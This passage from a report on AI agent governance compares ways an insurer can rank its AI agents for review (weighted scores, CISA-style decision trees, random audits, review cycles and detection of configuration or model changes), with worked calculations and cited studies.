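| IT support agent | 1.40 (1st) | 1.38 (2nd) | 1.56 (1st) | 1.26 (3rd) |
| Mail reader | 1.31 (2nd) | 1.24 (5th) | 1.21 (5th) | 1.48 (1st) |
| Fraud flagger | 1.29 (3rd) | 1.28 (4th) | 1.23 (4th) | 1.36 (2nd) |
| Claims payer | 1.24 (4th) | 1.36 (3rd) | 1.25 (3rd) | 1.12 (4th) |
| Denial recommender | 1.22 (5th) | 1.40 (1st) | 1.17 (6th) | 1.10 (5th) |
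| Meeting assistant | 1.18 (6th) | 1.18 (6th) | 1.29 (2nd) | 1.06 (6th) |
| Copywriter | 0.31 (7th) | 0.34 (7th) | 0.31 (7th) | 0.28 (7th) |

The sum reliably ranks the copywriter as the least urgent agent, but it gives little basis for ranking the other six. With equal weights, their scores are only 0.22 apart, and an agent gains 0.20 if its owner raises its consequence rating by one point. Five of the six reach the top two under at least one of these sets of weights. Nobody has evidence for choosing one set over another, and Hellsten and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is subjective and can change priorities substantially.

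The method of scaling matters just as much. If the insurer used consequence-weighted reach, the denial recommender would come first and the mail reader would drop from second to sixth. Dividing by the highest score on the list also makes each agent's total depend on the other agents' scores. If the insurer narrowed the access of the IT support agent and the meeting assistant, the highest privilege score would fall from 9 to 5. The claims payer's total would then rise from 1.24 to 1.60, putting it in first place even though nothing about it had changed. Dividing by an agreed, fixed maximum for each scale would prevent this.

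### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying the factors makes sense when harm requires all of them at once. The usual example is expected loss, which is the probability of an event times the loss it would cause, and is zero if either factor is zero.

Multiplying the three scores is misleading because each ranking describes a different way for an agent to be dangerous, and one is enough. Five of the seven agents have nothing downstream, so a plain product gives all five a score of zero, and the IT support agent ties with the copywriter. Adding 1 to each downstream count removes the zeros, but an agent that is dangerous in only one way can still rank low. The IT support agent then scores 2 × 9 × 1 = 18, while the mail reader scores 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 and ranks sixth, although three agents act on its records.

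Hellsten and colleagues also give a formula for scoring software flaws, which multiplies severity by an urgency factor and by 1 plus the probability of attack. The added 1 keeps the score from falling to near zero when an attack is unlikely. But the urgency factor runs from 0.2 to 1, so a flaw with the maximum severity of 10 and the lowest urgency can't score more than 10 × 0.2 × 2 = 4, even if an attack is certain. They describe both of their formulas as heuristics and leave testing them to later work.

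### The Degree of Autonomy score

Narayanan and Nagaraj use a product and a sum together in their materiality score for financial agents, which they call the Degree of Autonomy score:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T.

I is the agent's impact, from 1 to 10. The business owner assigns it, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. A is the autonomy level:

| A | Oversight |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action |
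| 2 | Actions go ahead after a delay unless a person steps in |
| 3 | A person reviews the combined logs daily |
| 4 | A person sees only the exceptions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

T is the sum of the points assigned to each of the agent's tools. A tool gets 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from outside, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. T can't exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. The top tier starts at 28.5 and the middle tier at 15.2.

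The cap on T limits how much a large number of tools can raise an agent's score. One agent in the simulated inventory indexes documents and logs with 60 read-only tools. It has an impact of 2 and an autonomy level of 1. Its tools add up to 30, which the cap reduces to 20, so its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 and it stays in the bottom tier. A plain sum of I × A and the uncapped tool total would give it 2 + 30 = 32, more than it would give the agent that values collateral (29) or the one that warns of breached limits (30.5).

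Tools can add at most 8 points, which isn't enough to lift an agent out of the bottom tier by themselves. But they can raise the tier of an agent near a boundary, so the claim in the paper's summary that the number of tools can never raise an agent's tier is wrong. For example, an agent with I = 8 and A = 3 scores 14.4 before its tools are counted, and five read-only tools raise its score to 15.4, which puts it in the middle tier. The cap also hides differences in severity, because four tools that make irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, add the same 8 points as 40 read-only tools.

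A more serious weakness concerns agents with great impact and slow oversight. If I = 10 and A = 3, the score is at most

0.6 × 10 × 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 26,

so the agent can never enter the top tier. The inventory's trade execution agent has a score of 35.2 because nobody reviews its individual actions. If somebody began reading its logs once a day, its score would fall to 23.2 and it would move to the middle tier, although it could still make a full day of bad trades before anyone noticed. A simple override would fix this: any agent with an impact of 9 or 10 goes in the top tier, whatever its oversight.

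The score would also misplace the insurer's denial recommender. Narayanan and Nagaraj give an impact of 5 to agents whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker, and the employee's sign-off makes the autonomy level 1. With two read-only sources, the agent scores 3.4 out of 38. If employees sign without reading, an autonomy level of 5 is more accurate, which raises the score to 15.4, just inside the middle tier. The score therefore depends heavily on how carefully employees review the recommendations, which no inventory field records.

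The mail reader would also score low, because the formula includes consequence and privilege but not dependency, which has a separate graph. The weights and the cap are design choices that the researchers tried only in simulation. They say a real organization would have to calibrate the cap against its own data.

### Taking the highest of the three

Another rule gives each agent its best result from the three rankings. On the scales used for the sum, the denial recommender, the IT support agent and the mail reader all get 1.00. The claims payer gets 0.80, the meeting assistant 0.78, the fraud flagger 0.67 and the copywriter 0.20.

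This rule doesn't let a low score cancel a high one, so it keeps all six agents that matter. The price is a long list. Suppose each ranking selects 100 of the insurer's 400 workflows, and the rankings are unrelated. Together they select about

400 × (1 − 0.75³) = 231

workflows, and the insurer can review 100. It could cut each list to about the top 37, but that would pass over agents that rank fairly high on several lists without leading any of them. The claims payer is one. If each ranking had a single place, the insurer would never review the agent that pays its claims.

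The rule therefore works as a first filter. The insurer still needs a second step that takes account of how the scores occur together.

### CISA's decision tree

A decision tree consists of questions in a fixed order, and it ends in an action instead of a number. The best-known one in software security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed it to avoid some of the problems with CVSS scores. CISA (2022) adapted it for US government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, with four questions:

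| Question about the flaw | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting it? | No evidence; public proof of concept; active attacks |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much control does it give them? | Partial; total |
| How badly would it affect essential work and public well-being? | Low; medium; high |

These answers can combine in 36 ways (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), and CISA assigns each combination to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving both supervisors and senior leaders.

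In the tree, the same answer can change the outcome in one branch but not in another. For example, a flaw might have a public proof of concept and give attackers total control, but be impossible for them to automate. On a system with a high effect on essential work, the outcome is Attend, and it becomes Act once attacks begin. On a system with a low effect, the outcome is Track before and after attacks begin. A weighted sum would have raised the second system's priority when the attacks began.

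The answer about essential work has a large influence on the result:

| Effect on essential work and well-being | Track | Track* | Attend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* applied the tree to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. When every flaw was set to "medium", 37 landed above Track, and when every flaw was set to "high", more than half did. A tree can also select too few flaws. Hellsten and colleagues applied the same questions to 659 flaw records from a reconstructed power-grid network, and 621 ended up in Track. Anyone designing a tree should run it on the whole inventory and count how many items land in each category before adopting it.

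In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set their repair deadlines using four factors. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from the Carnegie Mellon University center that maintains SSVC, turns these factors into yes-or-no questions. The questions are whether CISA's catalog lists the flaw as exploited, whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers can automate the attack and whether the attack gives them total control. The 16 combinations of answers lead to five outcomes, from waiting for the next major upgrade to a repair within three days plus a check for intruders. The tree omits the earlier question about essential work, which depended most on local judgment. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

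### A draft tree for agents

The insurer can write a decision tree of similar size. It starts with the agent's access, because a quick change to that access may make a review unnecessary.

1. **Does the agent have dangerous access?** It does if it can take over an account that pays money or manages other accounts. It also does if it handles text from outsiders, reaches private data, and can send data out of the company or change business records. This is a slightly narrower version of Meta's three properties.
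2. **If so, does its job require that access?** If not, the outcome is "cut access". Someone removes the access within days and then starts again at the first question.
3. **Could its worst mistake do serious harm?** This means a consequence rating of 4 or 5.
4. **Does an agent that could do serious harm act on its output without an independent check?**

An agent can have up to three reasons for review: dangerous access that its job requires, serious harm, and a "yes" to the last question. An agent with two or more goes in "review first", and an agent with one goes in "review next". An agent with none is not reviewed until something about it changes.

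| Agent | Dangerous access | Serious harm | Feeds such an agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims payer | Yes, required | Yes | No | Review first |
| Mail reader | No | No | Yes | Review next |
| Denial recommender | No | Yes | No | Review next |
| Fraud flagger | No | No | Yes | Review next |
| IT support agent | Yes, not required | No | No | Cut access |
| Meeting assistant | Yes, not required | No | No | Cut access |
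| Copywriter | No | No | No | Wait |

The claims payer takes one of the two reviews, and three agents tie for the other. A sensible tie-break gives the next place to the ranking that has had the fewest reviews so far, with consequence going first if rankings are level. The claims payer's review counts towards both access and consequence, so the next place goes to dependency. The mail reader has more agents downstream than the fraud flagger, so it takes the second review. The denial recommender comes third and the fraud flagger fourth. Spreading the reviews across the rankings also gives the insurer some evidence about which ranking's reviews turn up the most faults.

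The two reviews take 32 hours, and cutting access takes another four. After 36 hours, the insurer has dealt with the most pressing problem it knows of in four of the six agents.

This result is awkward because the denial recommender has the highest consequence rating but has to wait. An insurer that worries most about wrongful denials could decide that serious harm alone is enough for "review first". It would then review the denial recommender along with the claims payer, and the mail reader would come third. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* treats such differences as legitimate if each team documents its choice and applies it consistently. It recommends writing a tree as a text file with one line for each combination of answers, so that two teams can see exactly where they disagree.

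A tree also shows which missing facts are worth looking up. CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer and has its analysts make the most reasonable assumption from past events. The insurer has few past events to go on, but it can try both answers and see whether the agent's class changes. The claims payer is in the first class whether or not another agent uses its output, but the copywriter's class depends on this, so the insurer should find out if it doesn't know.

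### Gaming the rules and explaining a rank

Any rule with a threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it. In the draft tree, getting a rating reduced from 4 to 3 may remove the only reason for a review. Under the Degree of Autonomy score, the owner of the trade execution agent could move it out of the top tier by promising to read the logs every day. An owner could also split an agent in two, so that one half reads private files and the other sends mail. Neither half would have all the properties of dangerous access, though together they could do as much damage as before. The remedy for splitting is to apply the questions to the whole workflow, including any agents that pass data to each other.

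Some changes that lower a rank are welcome, however. In the deadline tree that CERT/CC describes, an unlisted flaw that attackers can automate and that gives them total control has a deadline of three days if outsiders can reach the system and 60 days if they can't. An agency that takes the system off the public network gains eight weeks and is also safer. The insurer can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones by accepting a lower rank only on evidence from a system, such as a directory export showing that the access is gone. An edited form or a promise about future oversight should go to the person who countersigns the ratings.

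Owners are more likely to make useful changes if they understand why their agent ranks where it does. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* requires every question and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert. The fraud flagger's owner can't act on a score of 1.29 alone. The tree gives a reason, which is that the claims payer acts on the flags and nobody checks them first. The owner can dispute that if it is untrue, or add a check.

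### When a simple rule beats a formula

Scores with decimals look more precise than the insurer's knowledge justifies. The mail reader's 1.31 and the fraud flagger's 1.29 differ by a tenth of one rating step, so in practice they are tied. Broad labels don't necessarily help. Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM formula has five risk labels, but it put one of their 13 agents in "high", none in "critical" or "low", and the other 12 in the two bands between "low" and "high". The simpler test behind their high-risk quadrant looks only at autonomy and tools. It split the same agents seven to six, and a reviewer can apply it without a calculator.

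A complex formula is worth using when somebody can fit its weights to outcomes. Lockheed Martin, several of whose employees worked with Hellsten on the comparison of scoring systems, did this for its own score, IronMiner. Its analysts started with thousands of possible facts about each software flaw and kept the 26 that best predicted whether the flaw was in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, which had 984 entries in August 2023. The insurer will find too few faults each year to fit even three weights this way.

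The insurer can use a one-line rule instead of a formula or a tree for some agents. The rule can send an agent straight to review if it can move large sums without approval or give itself new permissions. This works as long as the rule selects far fewer agents than the team has time to review. The tree can then rank the rest, where the right order is less obvious.

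## Scheduling reviews and repeating them after changes

The decision tree ranks the insurer's agents, but scheduling the reviews also requires an estimate of how long each will take. So far every review has taken 16 hours. Many could be shorter, because reviewers can usually infer what to look for from the reason an agent ranked high.

### Matching the review to the reason

| Reason for the high rank | Question to answer | Review | Hours |
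|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | What can the agent do that its job doesn't require? | Access check | 4 |
| Dependency | How often does it pass on something wrong? | Output test | 8 |
| Consequence | Could any part of the job go badly wrong? | Full review | 16 |

In an access check, the reviewer works out the agent's effective authority and removes whatever the job doesn't need. For the IT support agent, this takes two hours to trace credentials and two hours to replace its administrator rights. Watching it handle password requests would add little, since the main danger is what it could do outside that job.

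In an output test, the reviewer measures how often an agent passes errors to other agents. For the mail reader, the reviewer could pick 90 past letters at random and compare each with the record the agent made from it. At five minutes a letter, this would take seven and a half hours. The test won't show how the mail reader handles a letter written to deceive it, which a full review would cover.

An agent that ranks high for consequence needs a full review because the harm could start almost anywhere. The denial recommender might misread a policy or apply an outdated rule, or employees might approve its recommendations without reading them. An access check would miss these problems because the agent only reads claims and policies, and it needs both. An agent that ranks high for several reasons, such as the claims payer, also needs a full review.

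### Spending 44 hours

Suppose the insurer has 44 hours for its next round of reviews, which is about ten days' worth of its two reviewers' time.

| Agent | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| IT support agent | Access check | 4 |
| Meeting assistant | Access check | 4 |
| Mail reader | Output test | 8 |
| Fraud flagger | Output test | 8 |
| Denial recommender | Full review | 16 |
| One agent picked at random from the rest of the 400 | Quick check | 4 |

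Full reviews of the five named agents would have taken 80 hours instead of 40. However, a reviewer who tests only the fraud flagger's outputs may overlook a problem with its access.

The plan leaves out the claims payer, although the decision tree put it first. A full review of the payer would fit only if the insurer dropped the denial recommender's review or both output tests. The payer can wait more safely than the recommender because the insurer can require a person to approve each payment until the payer is reviewed. An employee already signs off on the recommender's output, but its review has to establish, among other things, whether that sign-off works.

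The payment system should enforce the temporary rule by holding each payment until someone releases it. If the agent pays 200 claims a day and each approval takes two minutes, employees will spend almost seven hours a day on approvals. The insurer should therefore set an end date for the rule and review the claims payer first in the next round.

Employees may also approve payments without checking them. The insurer can test this by planting errors, as it can for the denial recommender's sign-off. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes blocking each planted action before it takes effect and measuring how long approvals take. If employees release most of the planted payments, the rule isn't containing the agent, and the agent's review can't be postponed.

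### How many random reviews are enough

The four hours for a random agent are worth keeping, even though they may look like the easiest to cut, because only random reviews can show how many faults the ranking misses. Doing more of them reveals more about those faults. Random reviews also give the owners of low-ranked agents a reason to keep their records accurate.

Suppose a share f of all workflows has a serious fault, and a review always finds a fault that is present. One random review finds nothing with probability 1 − f, and n independent reviews all find nothing with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one faulty workflow with probability q, the insurer needs

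(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − q.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − f).

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose auditing whether researchers at AI companies understand the work that AI does for them. They state that if 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. The formula gives the same number, since ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, which rounds up to 17.

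The formula assumes a very long list. On a list of 400, each review that finds nothing removes a sound workflow from the pool, so the next one is slightly more likely to find a fault. If D of the N workflows are faulty, the exact probability that n reviews all find nothing is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with n factors.

| Share with a serious fault | Faulty workflows among 400 | Reviews for 99% detection, very long list | Reviews for 99% detection, list of 400 |
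|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 17 | 16 |
| 5% | 20 | 90 | 81 |
| 1% | 4 | 459 | 273 |

The correction hardly matters when faults are common, but when only 1% of workflows are faulty, the uncorrected formula would give more reviews than there are workflows. Even with the correction, the insurer would spend 1,296 of its 1,600 yearly hours to be 99% sure of finding at least one of 20 faulty workflows. If only four were faulty, it would need 4,368 hours, or almost three years of its review time. Random reviews can therefore reveal a widespread problem quickly, but finding rare faults depends on the ranking. Bodkin and colleagues similarly recommend choosing some audits at random, to track trends, and relying on signs of risk when failures are rare.

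The assumption that a review always finds the fault is weak for a four-hour check. Four quick checks take as long as one full review, so they find more faults on average only if each finds more than a quarter of the faults present. Quick checks also make it harder to estimate how many faults the ranking missed, because nobody knows how many the checks missed. The insurer could instead save the four hours from each of four rounds for one full review.

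The formula also explains why the mail reader's output test uses 90 letters. If the agent gets 5% of letters wrong, a random sample of 90 has a 99% chance of including at least one error.

### What tax audits show about mixing methods

Tax authorities face the same choice between reviewing the most suspicious cases and sampling from all cases. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does both. It audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to measure underpayment across the country, and it separately audits returns that look likely to understate the tax owed.

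Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one program could do both jobs. Using results from the random audits for 2006 to 2014, they simulated an agency that could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year. Because they already knew each return's audit result, they could calculate how well each selection method would have done. They ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

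| How the agency chose returns | Extra tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |

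Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the error by more than half and reduced the extra tax by about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Purely targeted selection found the most tax, so the study doesn't show that random audits pay for themselves. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the prediction model's mistakes led to audits of a varied mix of returns, so the model kept learning without random selection. They warn that this might not work with a larger population and budget.

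The last method in the table gives every return a known chance of selection, which is higher for riskier returns. The agency then weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten returns. This removes the systematic error, but individual estimates vary a lot. The 0.4% is an average over the 20 runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 31%.

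If the insurer reserved a tenth of its 100 yearly reviews for random selection, it would have only ten random reviews, compared with the simulated agency's 60 a year, so its estimates would be much rougher. A fifth is more sensible for a list this short. Even then, if ten of the 320 workflows outside the top 80 are faulty, 20 random reviews have only about a 48% chance of finding any of them.

Even careful audits miss problems. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS adjusts its random-audit results for underpayment that its examiners failed to detect, which raises its estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO also found that the IRS had not analyzed why its examiners miss so much. The insurer should therefore treat its estimate of missed faults as a minimum. When an incident exposes a fault in an agent that passed review, the insurer should also find out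 why the reviewer missed it.

### How often to come back

Internal auditors usually set the time between reviews by risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* gives example cycles of 12 to 18 months for high-risk areas, 19 to 24 months for moderate-risk ones and 25 to 36 months for low-risk ones. Auditors may also leave low-risk areas out altogether. The institute's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year. The guide recommends more frequent updates, and some audit teams use a "rolling" plan that they can change at any time.

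The insurer can turn this into a budget by sorting its workflows into tiers, where all workflows in a tier get the same depth and frequency of review. The hours per review are averages because the type of review still depends on the reason for an agent's rank.

| Tier | Workflows | Time between reviews | Average hours per review | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 1 year | 16 | 640 |
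| Moderate | 120 | 2 years | 8 | 480 |
| Low | 240 | 3 years | 4 | 320 |
| Total | 400 | | | 1,440 |

This leaves 160 of the 1,600 hours for agents that change between reviews. The IIA notes that audit chiefs often reserve part of their plan for later requests. The budget has no room for random reviews, but the insurer could drop the low tier's regular checks and use those 320 hours for 20 full reviews of random workflows in that tier. It would then review far fewer low-tier agents each year, but in much more depth.

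A yearly cycle may be too slow for some findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly audit findings go out of date. Findings about a model's behavior go out of date fastest, those about surrounding systems such as logging and access controls last longer, and those about who makes decisions last longest. The paper covers companies that build advanced models, but the comparison probably holds for companies that use them too. The insurer could retest the mail reader's output every few months and confirm its owner only once a year.

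### Changes that cancel a past review

A review describes an agent as it was on one day. Some later changes make all or part of the result unreliable, regardless of when the next review is scheduled.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or credential | The agent can do more | Access check |
| Removed approval step, or higher autonomy level | Mistakes take effect before anyone sees them | Full review |
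| New dependent | Errors reach people the reviewer didn't consider | Output test for the new use |
| New base model | The same input may produce a different output | Output test |
| Departed owner | Nobody answers for the agent | New owner confirms the record |

Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that cancel an assessment, changes that require a partial retest and changes that have no effect on the assessment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluation when a robot's physical authority or core behavior changes.

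The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Under aviation rules, a software tool used in certifying aircraft needs new approval if a change affects how its outputs support certification, however small the change looks (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that even minor edits to a prompt can alter an agent's behavior. At the insurer, one new word in the denial recommender's prompt could matter more than a complete redesign of the screen that shows its advice.

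A full review after every edit would be unworkable. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reconstructs the history of Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews. Between 26 March and 31 August 2026, its developers made 27 dated groups of code changes, but only three releases to the live service were relevant to its behavior. A full review after each group of changes would have taken 432 hours, compared with 48 hours for a full review after each of the three releases. Two of those releases included a new voice model, so both would have needed at least an output test.

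### Detecting changes by comparison

To notice these changes, the insurer can save a copy of each agent's configuration after each review and have software compare it with the current one. The copy should include the prompt, model version, tools and their descriptions, credentials, approval steps and owner. The software can compare them quickly using a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. If any character changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. The insurer also needs the full text to see what changed and judge whether it matters.

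Narayanan and Nagaraj set the frequency of these checks by tier. For the top tier, software checks the prompt's hash for changes every time the agent runs and checks the model version with the supplier every hour. Both checks are daily for the middle tier and weekly for the bottom one. A changed prompt suspends the agent until someone reviews the change. This seems too strict for a corrected spelling mistake, but it stops staff from changing an important agent without telling anyone.

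Comparison works well for changes that appear in the saved fields, as the test of AgentRiskBOM showed. It misses others:

- **New dependents.** If the personnel department starts using the mail reader's records, nothing in the mail reader's own configuration changes. The insurer has to compare the dependency graph as well.
- **Models that change under the same name.** *Reliability of AI Agents* points out that a fixed model name doesn't guarantee a fixed model, because the supplier can update what it serves under that name.
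- **Changes in the work itself.** A new type of insurance policy may bring letters unlike any in the original test.

Regular tests can catch some of these. The insurer could keep the 90 letters from the mail reader's output test, along with the correct records, and have software run them through the agent every week. The insurer would have to add new letters as the mail changes. The number of test cases matters as much as the schedule. In Kang and Wang's demonstration, software re-evaluates any agent whose last test is more than seven days old, but each agent's initial evaluation used only five prompts, which have a 23% chance of revealing an error that affects 5% of requests.

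An expiry date is a useful backstop for undetected changes. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an assessment could lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it with new information. Each tier's review cycle can set the expiry date, so a moderate-tier agent's assessment would lapse after two years even if its configuration never appeared to change.

### The cost of suspending agents at every model update

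Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending every agent affected by a model update until it passes its tests again. The argument for this is that the old test results come from a model the agent no longer uses, and that the supplier's release would otherwise bypass the company's own change controls.

Before an agent can return, software has to collect new samples of its written reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. The minimum is 500 samples for an agent in the top tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the bottom one. With the insurer's tiers, that comes to

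40 × 500 + 120 × 200 + 240 × 50 = 56,000 samples.

People have to check at least 10% of these, or 5,600. At five minutes each, this takes 467 hours, or three and a half months of the two reviewers' time if they do nothing else. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. If the insurer's supplier kept that pace, the last agents would return to service just before the next update stopped them all again. Exempting the low tier, which the rule allows, would still leave 367 hours of checking.

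Suspending the agents could cost more than checking them. In the earlier example, the agent that pays claims had to be running again within 36 hours of an outage. The reviewers could check it first, but employees would still have to do the work of hundreds of other agents for weeks.

Testing the new model before switching avoids most of this. In Kang and Wang's design, the new version enters the registry as a draft while the current one stays in use. The draft takes over only if it passes the same tests and scores higher overall. If it fails, the company loses only what it spent on the test. The supplier must offer fixed versions and keep the old one available long enough, so the insurer should ask for both in its contracts.

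The insurer can also reduce the human work by reusing saved test cases. Suppose it has 90 cases for each of its 40 high-tier agents, and the new model gives a noticeably different answer in 10% of them. A person then checks nine answers per agent, which takes 45 minutes, or 30 hours for all 40 agents. With one update every 110 days, this takes about 100 hours a year, which fits within the 160 hours left after scheduled reviews. Doing the same for the moderate tier would add 90 hours per update, so the insurer would have to drop some scheduled reviews or test those agents with fewer cases.

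Immediate suspension is still reasonable when a supplier replaces a model without notice and an agent could do serious harm before anyone tests it. Even then, a temporary rule may be enough. The agent that pays claims could keep preparing payments while an employee approves each one. The agent that recommends denials could stop for the few hours it takes to run its saved cases, because employees can assess claims without it.
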